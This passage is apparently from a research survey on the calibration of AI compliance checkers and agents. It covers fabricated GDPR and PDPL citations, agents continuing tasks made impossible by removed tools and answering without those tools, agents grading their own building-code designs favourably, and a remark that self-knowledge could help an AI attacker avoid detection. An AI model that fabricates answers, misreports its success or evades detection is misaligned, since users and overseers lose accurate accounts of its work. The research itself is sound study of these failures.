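If the three models' shared answers were treated as correct on the 11,161 unanimous pairs, each model would score 100%, and a fourth model's score would show only how often it agreed with them. Agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if the models made independent mistakes. Three models that were each wrong 10% of the time would then all be wrong on only 0.1% of pairs. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every pair and still be wrong on 10%. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some mistakes but not all, and the agreement rate alone can't show how many they share.

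In nearly all the disputed pairs, two models had agreed, but the majority answer matched the analysts' label only 64% of the time. The classifier in the table did better because it learned from the analysts' labels which model to trust on each kind of text. On the unanimous pairs, the classifier agreed with the models' labels only 66% of the time. This could mean that the models' labels are poor or that a classifier trained on disputed pairs does badly on other pairs, and nobody can tell which without human labels.

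Models' labels can still be useful for training. Akasukpe and colleagues trained a search tool on 4,930 pairs that models had labelled unanimously and found no clear difference from training it on 1,616 pairs labelled by people. They would need people to check a random sample of the unanimous labels before using them for validation. If analysts checked 300 labels and found no mistakes, the error rate would very likely be 1% or less.

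Adding human labels only for disputed pairs does not solve the problem. When the researchers held 5,000 of these labels fixed in the alternating method, the combined ECE rose from 0.292 to 0.364, because the method then adjusted every model to fit the hardest cases.

Models can also influence the human answer keys used to test them. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) checked shopping sites against Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) and corrected human errors found when a model's answers differed. The corrections probably improved the key, but this procedure finds only the human errors that the model did not share, so it tends to raise the model's measured agreement with the key.

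### Fifteen texts in Quebec

Researchers have reported perfect scores for some compliance tools. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) tests an agent that scores French texts from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (full compliance) and flags any text that scores 0.80 or lower. The agent uses gpt-oss-120b and a library of thirteen legal documents, including Canada's federal privacy act, Quebec's Law 25 on personal information, and by-laws of the city of Trois-Rivières.

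The agent correctly classified all fifteen texts in the test, five that complied with the law and ten that did not. Because the test was so small, the 95% confidence interval is 72% to 100% for the share of violations flagged (recall) and 57% to 100% for the share of compliant texts passed.

The violations were also blatant. A language model wrote the texts as statements by invented governments, and in one, a state cuts off all medicine exports to another, including essential medicines for civilians. No score fell between 0.05 and 0.90, so the test does not measure how the agent handles borderline cases. It also does not show that the agent applied the documents in its library, because when scoring a text, the agent receives one general summary of three passages, the same for every text, and does not look up the relevant provision. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge these limits and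 say that the results show that the system works, not how accurate it would be in realistic conditions.

If the agent fails to return a score, the evaluation counts the text as flagged. This is a cautious choice for a company that wants to miss nothing, but it can make a broken tool look good. An agent that crashed on all fifteen texts would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. The rule made no difference here because every text received a score. On longer or messier documents, readers would need the failure rate as well as the recall. The tool in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) labels such cases separately. In 396 checks of loan applications against a lender's rules, it marked 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review.

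The agent also had a "calibration rate" of 100%, meaning that every score fell within the acceptable range that annotators had chosen for that text before the test. The ranges were 0.65 to 1 for compliant texts, 0 to 0.45 for texts with one violation, and 0 to an upper limit between 0.25 and 0.35 for texts with several violations.

This is not calibration in the probabilistic sense, because it compares scores with an annotator's expectations instead of with outcomes. The scores also measure how fully a text complies, not how likely the verdict is to be right. Even if one reads them as probabilities of compliance, the calibration rate and ECE can point in opposite directions:

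- A system that gave 0.70 to every compliant text and 0.20 to every other text would have a calibration rate of 100%. Yet all of its 70% texts would comply and none of its 20% texts would, for an ECE of 0.23.
- A system that gave every text a one-in-three chance of compliance would have an ECE of zero, since five of the fifteen comply. Its calibration rate would be 40%, because only six of its scores would fall inside the annotators' ranges.

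The difficulty of a test matters as much as the choice of measure. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a company that advertised accuracy above 94% for its legal research tool. The task was to identify whether one case explicitly overruled another, and programs that only count words do this almost perfectly.

### Verdicts that ignore the rule

A checker can also score well without using the rule it is given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on five open models with up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity. They kept each case the same and changed the rule in the prompt. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases when they deleted the rule, 8.2% when they replaced it with a rule from another area, and 7.0% when they turned "must" into "must not".

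The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate, and their accuracy stayed within 4 points of that without the rule. The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, which developers use to filter content, answered "compliant" almost every time and was right 51% of the time.

One explanation is that the cases were easy. A model hardly needs the text of the law to judge that a firm violated it by leaking customers' passwords. A model might also reasonably treat a rule that forbids keeping records as a misprint. Sadhu and colleagues found that the models did respond to changes in the rule in cases where deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. This check is partly circular because it selects cases in which the verdict had already changed.

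The result matters most when a rule changes. If a regulator lowers the limit for a solvent from 0.1% to 0.05% and the battery company pastes the new text into its question, a model that relies on its training may still apply the old limit. The company can test for this by changing the limit in the pasted text to one the product clearly fails and checking that the verdict changes. The models in this experiment had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may follow the supplied text more closely.

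### Privacy articles and drug labels

Models were overconfident in tests on privacy law and underconfident in tests on drug labels. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models which articles of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) answered a question. Some questions were traps with no valid answer. The models made up 90 citations, 82 of them to the Saudi law.

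Average confidence was 0.91 for the made-up citations and 0.95 for correct answers. If a company accepted only citations with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would let through 91% of the made-up ones. A stricter threshold would not help much, because it would also reject most of the correct answers.

The wrong citations were often plausible. On PDPL questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was to be off by one. A reader who looks up a neighbouring article will find text on a related subject and may not notice the error. In 15 trap answers on subjects with a well-known GDPR article, the models never transferred the GDPR article number to the Saudi law.

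*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 extracted facts from 1,000 drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a confidence score for each fact. Of the 110,664 facts that had a confidence score and were checked, 97.7% were fully correct. GPT-4.1 was underconfident in most sections of the labels, probably because the labels' standard format made extraction easier than its confidence implied.

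Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.012 for side effects but 0.214 for use in children, where the model was overconfident. An overall average would hide this overconfidence because side effects made up 57% of the checked facts and use in children less than 2%. Copying facts from a label is also easier than deciding whether the label complies with the law. On questions closer to the work of FDA reviewers, *FDARxBench* (2026) found that models still often failed to base answers on the label or to abstain when they should.

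*Vibe Building* (2026) tested compliance with building codes, comparing a system that relied on an outside verdict with agents that judged their own work. With the outside verdict, between 77% and 91% of designs complied across four language models. For Codex, a coding agent that judged its own work, the share was 83% with one model and 14% with another. With one model, 87% of the designs by another agent, Claude Code, passed the basic check, but only 30% still counted as successes once held-out checks were included.

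### Missed violations and false alarms

A regulator can't determine from these scores alone how far to trust a filing that a checker has passed, because that also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 10 of 100 filings break a rule, and a checker catches 7 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 lawful filings. Then 7 of the 16 flagged filings (44%) break a rule, as do 3 of the 84 passed filings (3.6%).

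The checker is right on 88 of the 100 filings, while a program that passed every filing would be right on 90. The checker is still more useful, because someone who reads the 16 filings it flags will find 7 violations, while the other program would flag none.

Now suppose violations are more common, and the checker still catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of lawful filings.

| Violations per 100 filings | Flagged | Flagged filings in breach | Passed | Passed filings in breach |
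|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 7 (44%) | 84 | 3 (3.6%) |
| 30 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 72 | 9 (12.5%) |
| 50 | 40 | 35 (87.5%) | 60 | 15 (25%) |

As violations become more common, a flag becomes more reliable and a pass becomes less so. If v is the share of filings in breach, r the share of violations that the checker catches, and f the share of lawful filings that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged filings in breach = rv / (rv + f(1 − v))

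share of passed filings in breach = (1 − r)v / ((1 − r)v + (1 − f)(1 − v))

Calibration also shifts, as it does in the screening of hypotheses. Assigning 96% confidence to every pass would be about right in the top row and 21 points too high in the bottom row. The regulator's best policy may change as well. If a missed violation costs twenty times as much as a manual review, and a review always finds the violation, the regulator should review any group of filings in which more than 5% are in breach. With 10 violations per 100 filings, it can leave the passed filings alone. With 30, it should review them all, so the checker saves no work.

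When violations are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed violations, even for a very accurate checker. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) reports a tool that checked 10,841 patent sentences, 5% of which broke the drafting rules. It caught every violation, and 91% of the sentences it flagged were real violations, which implies it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the acceptable sentences. If only 0.5% of sentences broke the rules, a tool with the same error rates would still catch every violation, but about half of its flags would be false.

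## Tests of whether agents know which tasks they can complete

Some technically feasible tasks are beyond every available agent, so companies need agents that decline or ask for help when they can't complete a task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 computing tasks that every agent tested had failed. Of these, 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault in the test, so they were feasible. The other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

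Knowing its limits can also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which one failed step can lead to detection. An agent that could tell in advance which steps would fail would be more useful to an attacker.

Researchers can check an agent's confidence that it can complete a task more easily than a forecast about an untried compound, because they can have the agent attempt the task. Most tests use programming tasks, where automatic checks show whether the code works.

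### Confidence before a single-step task

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public test set. They asked each model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, without solving it. They also warned the model that a later failure would be very costly. The same model then wrote the code in a separate conversation.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. This ability, measured by AUROC, also improved with capability only among the Claude models, though most of them still scored lower than several GPT and Llama models. The least overconfident model is therefore not necessarily the best at choosing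 tasks.

Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison. They cite research on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models were usually about as good as people, or better, at telling which questions they would get right.

### Accepting or declining paid work

In the next experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model play a software contractor. The model was offered nine contracts in sequence and could see the earlier offers, decisions and results. It could decline any contract, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers instructed it to maximise profit and to treat past failures as a sign that it had been overconfident. They ran 512 of these sequences, and the model was capable of completing half of the contracts overall.

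If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can complete and a share b of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

profit = (a − b)/2

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less confident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general capability did not guarantee better learning. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, even after failing on half the earlier contracts.

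The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model with a low threshold accepts 98% of the contracts it can complete and 92% of those it can't, for an average profit of 3 cents. With the same ratings and a higher threshold, it might accept 70% of the contracts it can complete and 30% of those it can't, and average 20 cents. It would earn more by rejecting more low-rated contracts, even though it ranked contracts no better.

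Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and left out the 676 on which the models differed. This let them give nearly all the models the same contracts, with slightly adjusted lists for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. But it made the experiment easier in one respect, because a model could have earned the full 50 cents just by knowing which problems are hard for language models in general, with no knowledge of its own strengths. Some of the 193 problems may also have had faulty checks, like some of the command-line tasks that every agent failed.

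### Rational choices from wrong beliefs

A model could earn too little because its probabilities were wrong or because it made poor choices given those probabilities. To separate these causes, Barkan and colleagues treated the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs. They grouped contracts by how much the model had earned so far and, for each group, found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all the decisions fitted these thresholds.

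They then calculated how much the model would have to value money for its thresholds to make sense. Let u(w) be the value the model places on having w dollars, and let t be its threshold at that point. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

t · u(w + 1) + (1 − t) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

For every model, the values obtained this way rose with the amount of money, as a rational contractor's would. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their beliefs, and that their inflated beliefs led to poor results.

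The calculation about money adds less support than the thresholds do. The equation can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − t)/t) · (u(w) − u(w − 1))

If a threshold t is between 0 and 1, (1 − t)/t is positive. So if one extra dollar has a positive value, every other extra dollar must too, and any model with such thresholds would pass. The real evidence is that the models applied their thresholds consistently, which shows that their stated probabilities were closely related to their choices. This was not obvious beforehand.

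A contractor that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, since the gain and the loss are equal. All the models were more cautious than that, which is strange even if their choices were consistent. If risk aversion were the reason, a threshold of 80%, for example, would mean that each extra dollar was worth only a quarter as much as the one before, which is an extreme attitude to sums this small. The models may instead have partly corrected for their own inflated estimates of success, or followed the prompt's instruction to decline contracts they weren't confident about. In that case their caution made up for some of their overconfidence.

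Overestimating its chances of success still harms a model's decisions if nearly every estimate clears the threshold, because the model then accepts nearly every contract. Here it only missed out on profit, because gains and losses were equal. If each failure had cost $4, accepting them all would have lost an average of $1.50 per contract.

### Estimates during a long task

A short problem gives a model little chance to notice that it is failing. Barkan and colleagues therefore also used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported fault in existing software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of success. They told the agent in the prompt that they were testing its estimates, not its programming. This time they let reasoning models reason at length, because the tasks were too long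 to solve in hidden reasoning.

For most of the ten models and settings that Barkan and colleagues tried, the estimates didn't improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. GPT-4o, the weakest, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and the gap narrowed again. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted code.

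GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their code than after the first step. The other six models showed no significant improvement. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models on overconfidence or AUROC, and sometimes did worse.

### Estimates from a second agent

A company could also ask another agent to judge the agent doing the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

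Before the work started, the second agent could read the software but not run it. During the work, it saw the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards it saw the finished code. In one version of this last review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
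|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, hunting for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

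The estimates were too high in every case except one. Three quarters of the way through a task, Claude's average estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell between the start and this point in 97% of tasks, and GPT's fell in 71%. But Claude's estimates fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points on average) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped the work whenever confidence fell sharply would have stopped many tasks that were going to succeed.

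In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The two studies' results may differ because the models and tasks were different, or because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to look for signs of confusion.

Seeing the finished code did not reliably help the second agent predict success. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the second agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing plausible code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. For all three models, AUROC was 2 to 9 points higher before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could easily be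 due to chance.

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In a task about a library catalogue, the agent made a one-line change that failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of success because it resembled the surrounding code. The reviewer instructed to look for bugs gave it 25% because it found that a later step would drop the new information.

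A lower average estimate doesn't always mean better judgment. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on tasks that succeeded and 12 points on tasks that failed, so the estimates became more realistic but didn't separate good code from bad. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on the failures, which would be an improvement, but these differences could also be due to chance. The bug hunt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

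Someone who knew each model's success rate could have predicted its results better by ignoring the second agent. Predicting that rate for every task gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The second agent's best scores from its reviews before and after the work were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A company starting a new kind of task won't know the rate, but could estimate it from a few dozen trial runs.

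Agreement between models was no more reliable a guide to the outcome. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own code, using 25 tasks. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. GPT's code worked more often over the full 100 tasks, so both models may have rated it higher because it was better. Both were overconfident about their own code and each other's.

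### General difficulty and a model's own ability

When a model predicts that it will succeed on an easy-looking task, the prediction may reflect information about its own abilities, or only that most models could do the task. Moran and Whiting tried to separate the two by testing 20 models on six sets of questions, which covered general facts, academic subjects, legal reasoning, two levels of mathematics, and scientific programming. Before answering a question, each model gave a yes-or-no judgment of whether it could answer correctly.

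In their main comparison, Moran and Whiting give two models the same question and check whether a model that says it can answer does better than one that says it can't. Because the question is the same, its general difficulty can't explain why one model succeeds and the other fails. They measure the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence is unrelated to relative success.

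The average was 0.037 on the general facts, 0.025 on the harder mathematics and 0.072 on the easier mathematics. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy, this small relationship disappeared except on the easier mathematics. That restriction matters because a strong model that usually answers yes will tend to beat a weak model that usually answers no, even if neither can judge a particular question.

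On the easier mathematics, reasoning models often solved the problem in their reasoning before saying whether they could solve it. The relationship came almost entirely from pairing these models with models that had no reasoning training. A model can find out whether it can solve a problem by solving it first, but this doesn't help with a synthesis that takes a month.

In a further test, Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a confidence rating. The average answer of the whole group of models usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own rating did. For Llama 3.1-70B on scientific programming, AUROC was 0.66 for the group's average and 0.59 for the model's own rating. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on legal questions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.47, so even the group's average was barely better than chance.

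When the models' confidence matched their performance, it was mostly on questions that nearly all of them got right or nearly all got wrong. On questions about general facts, the correlation between the models' shared view of difficulty and actual difficulty was 0.59 overall, but only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed. The contractor experiment used only problems that all the models had solved or all had failed, so a model could look better at choosing contracts there than it would on a more typical mixture.

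Moran and Whiting found no evidence that models have significant knowledge of their own particular abilities. This conclusion fits their results, but the yes-or-no format limits what they can conclude. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer yes, so the comparison misses a difference that percentages might have shown. Moran and Whiting chose the format because different models use percentage scales differently.

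Comparing only models of similar accuracy also leaves out whether weaker models recognize their weakness and decline more work because of it, which would make them better contractors. But the models didn't show much of this self-knowledge either. How often a model answered yes was poorly related to how often it was right.

The reasoning that models wrote before answering contained information about their chance of success that their yes or no answers didn't reflect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on legal questions, a simple program that counted features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as length and words of doubt, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79. The program was trained on examples marked right or wrong, an advantage the model didn't have. Features of the question alone gave 0.66, so part of the program's success came from learning which kinds of question went badly. The improvement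 from adding features of the reasoning suggests that a model's reasoning can contain doubts that its final answer leaves out.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It finds that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and base decisions on it, though the extent depends on the kind of question. Both findings could be right if models mainly judge how hard a question is for language models in general. A model could then decide sensibly when to answer without knowing how it differs from other models.

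For a company with one agent, general difficulty may be enough to decide which tasks to hand over. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a program that predicted success on SWE-bench Verified using only properties of the task known beforehand. Its AUROC of 0.84 is as good as that of some systems that monitor the agent as it works. General difficulty helps less when a company is choosing between two similar agents. If one predicts that it can do the synthesis and the other predicts that it can't, Moran and Whiting's results give little reason to prefer the first.

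### Predicting a particular attempt

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A company that has already assigned a task needs to know whether the current attempt is going wrong, and it can't tell that from the task's difficulty.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent's confidence in its first few steps distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. It distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task less well, with an AUROC of 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in another.

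Even later in an attempt, the agent's confidence was less informative than the number of steps it had taken. Over all steps, confidence separated successful and failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of about 0.65 in both sets of results, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 for the step count. Long attempts often fail, so a simple time limit might work better than asking this agent whether it is likely to succeed. Larger models may judge their attempts better.

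*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early signs of uncertainty did not predict failure in agents that searched for information over many steps. These agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early doubts may have had little bearing on their final answers.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

An agent's failure at a hard task may be bad luck, but some tasks have no chance of success, and an agent ought to recognise them. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, had five models write their own examples. Each model wrote tasks it considered feasible for itself and tasks it considered infeasible, and later attempted 400 of each, with the option to decline. The best models treated a task the same way both times in 80% of cases, so every model contradicted itself at least 20% of the time. (The abstract reverses the figure.)

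The models were least consistent about missing information. When GPT-4o wrote tasks meant to be infeasible because of missing context, it later declined them for a matching reason only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for tasks meant to exceed its abilities. This is a problem for real plans, which often leave out details such as the solvent or the temperature. However, the models tested are old, and a consistent model could still be wrong about its limits.

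Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing tools. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks with a fixed list of tools, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. An agent asked to make a payment, for instance, would have no means of paying. This produced 1,036 tasks from four existing test sets. Two people checked 283 of them and found that 95% were impossible with the remaining tools.

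Each model was prompted to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The table shows results for six of the nine models. Its last column covers τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated airline and shop customers over several exchanges. The other figures are averages over the four test sets.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Impossible tasks wrongly continued | Wrongly continued on τ-bench |
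|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.5 did best, but it still continued with almost a quarter of the tasks labeled impossible. About 5% of those tasks were actually possible, so if it continued with all of them, its true rate could be as low as 19%. The rate could well be higher in ordinary use, because users rarely tell an agent to check for missing tools first.

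An agent that stopped every time would never wrongly continue, so the third column needs to be read with the second. The two GPT models completed fewer of the original tasks than the others. They may have stopped on some tasks they could have done, or tried and failed, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Larger Qwen3.5 models generally stopped more reliably, but Llama 3.1 405B stopped less often than Llama 3.1 70B. It tended to offer partial answers or other approaches instead of refusing. Longer reasoning cut wrong continuations by about 15 points in two medium-sized Qwen models but raised them by about 5 points in the largest. In that model, the reasoning version was more likely to suggest outside tools the user could try, while the other version just replied that it didn't have the tool.

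Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that users pay for) as stopping. In 91 of the 100 continuations that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools. A user who didn't know that a tool was missing might believe such an answer, whether the model had remembered it or made it up. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models remembered correct answers from public test data, but their count of correct answers can't be right, because it equals the total number of times models wrongly continued, and they describe some of those cases elsewhere as failures.

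Splitting the work between two models greatly reduced how often they wrongly continued with impossible tasks. A planner first broke the task into parts and identified what each part needed, and a second model carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but with 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the model that did the work. Listing the required tools before starting probably makes a missing one easier to notice. A planner that stopped too readily would get the same low rate, so a company copying this arrangement would also need to check how many possible tasks the planner turned down.

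## What happens when people and institutions rely on these judgments

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a plan is workable or lawful get an answer without a probability, and they decide from its wording whether to act on it or check it. Researchers have used exam and trivia questions to measure how well people judge answers this way. Since 2024, journalists and lawsuits have also documented what happens when governments rely on such answers.

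### How wording affects trust

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often people accept them. They tested GPT-4o from May 2024 and two Llama 3.1 models from July 2024 on 7,494 multiple-choice questions, each asked in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely express confidence in words unless asked, so the prompts included sample answers that expressed certainty or doubt. Annotators sorted GPT-4o's phrases by strength, with "I think" as weak and "I am 100% sure it is" as strong. Software trained on the annotators' labels sorted the Llama models' phrases.

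Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of all its answers, so strong wording was a sign of somewhat better accuracy. For the larger Llama model, the figures were 36% and 33%, so readers could not treat strong wording as a sign of better accuracy.

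To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Each question came with the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the AI 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

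Hiding the answers ensured that participants responded only to the wording, but it kept them from considering whether an answer looked plausible, as people normally do. The stakes were also low, since getting the capital of Kiribati wrong has far less serious consequences than selling an unlawful battery additive.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate what they call overreliance risk. For GPT-4o in English this is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, and for the smaller Llama model in Japanese it is 55%. They did not directly observe how often people accepted wrong answers, since the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. The multiplication also assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, which is less likely when they can read the answers.

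Whether 66% reliance in English is too high depends on the model. Someone who needs to be 80% sure before acting could reasonably accept all of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers, since 89% of them were right. The same person should accept none from the smaller Llama model, whose strongly worded answers were right 62% of the time. A user who doesn't know how accurate a model is can't tell from the wording whether to accept its answers.

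More hedging would not necessarily reduce overreliance. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. People also relied on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones, and most chatbots answer without one by default.

Other research found that people overestimate how sure a model is. Steyvers and colleagues ran online experiments with 301 people in the United States (UC Irvine, 2025). *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) cites Steyvers's finding that users were more confident in models' answers than the models' internal probabilities warranted. It also cites an experiment in which people thought an AI system was more confident than a person who gave the same response.

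### Confidence before and after a task

Cash and colleagues of Carnegie Mellon University compared chatbots' confidence with people's. Between November 2023 and January 2024, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people predicted the results of American football games and estimated their own accuracy. ChatGPT got 66% right and estimated 67%, while Bard got 57% right and estimated 66%. People were slightly underconfident; they got 61% right and estimated 59%. In March 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted an average of 6.13 of nine Oscar winners correctly over 15 runs, and its average estimate was also 6.13. People overestimated their score on the same task.

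*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary for the university, describes both people and chatbots as generally overconfident. The football and Oscar results were more mixed, although the chatbots made few predictions.

The clearest difference between people and chatbots appeared in a drawing game that Cash and colleagues ran in May and June 2024. Players guessed what 20 rough sketches showed, without feedback. They estimated their score before the game, after five practice sketches with feedback, and again at the end.

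| | Correct guesses out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4, 30 runs | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate after the game, while both chatbots' estimates became much less accurate.

ChatGPT was still about as good as people at telling which of its guesses were right. The AUROC of its confidence in individual guesses was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's was 0.74, but only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right. A user would therefore have learned more by asking ChatGPT which guesses were doubtful than by asking how many were right.

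These chatbots are now old, and reading sketches was a fairly new ability for them. Also, 30 runs of one model vary less than 30 people do. Two later studies used factual questions and added Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. Bittel reports that Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the others.

Cash told Bittel that when an answer matters, users should ask the chatbot how confident it is. If it reports low confidence, they probably shouldn't trust the answer. High confidence is less informative, because the chatbots also reported it when they had done badly.

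### New York City's business chatbot

Overconfidence is a separate fault from error, so a model can be overconfident and still turn out to be right. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review. On New Year's Day 2026, Gemini reported that Indiana had beaten Alabama and Georgia had beaten Ole Miss, before either college football game had started. Both reports were overconfident, though only the one about Georgia turned out to be wrong.

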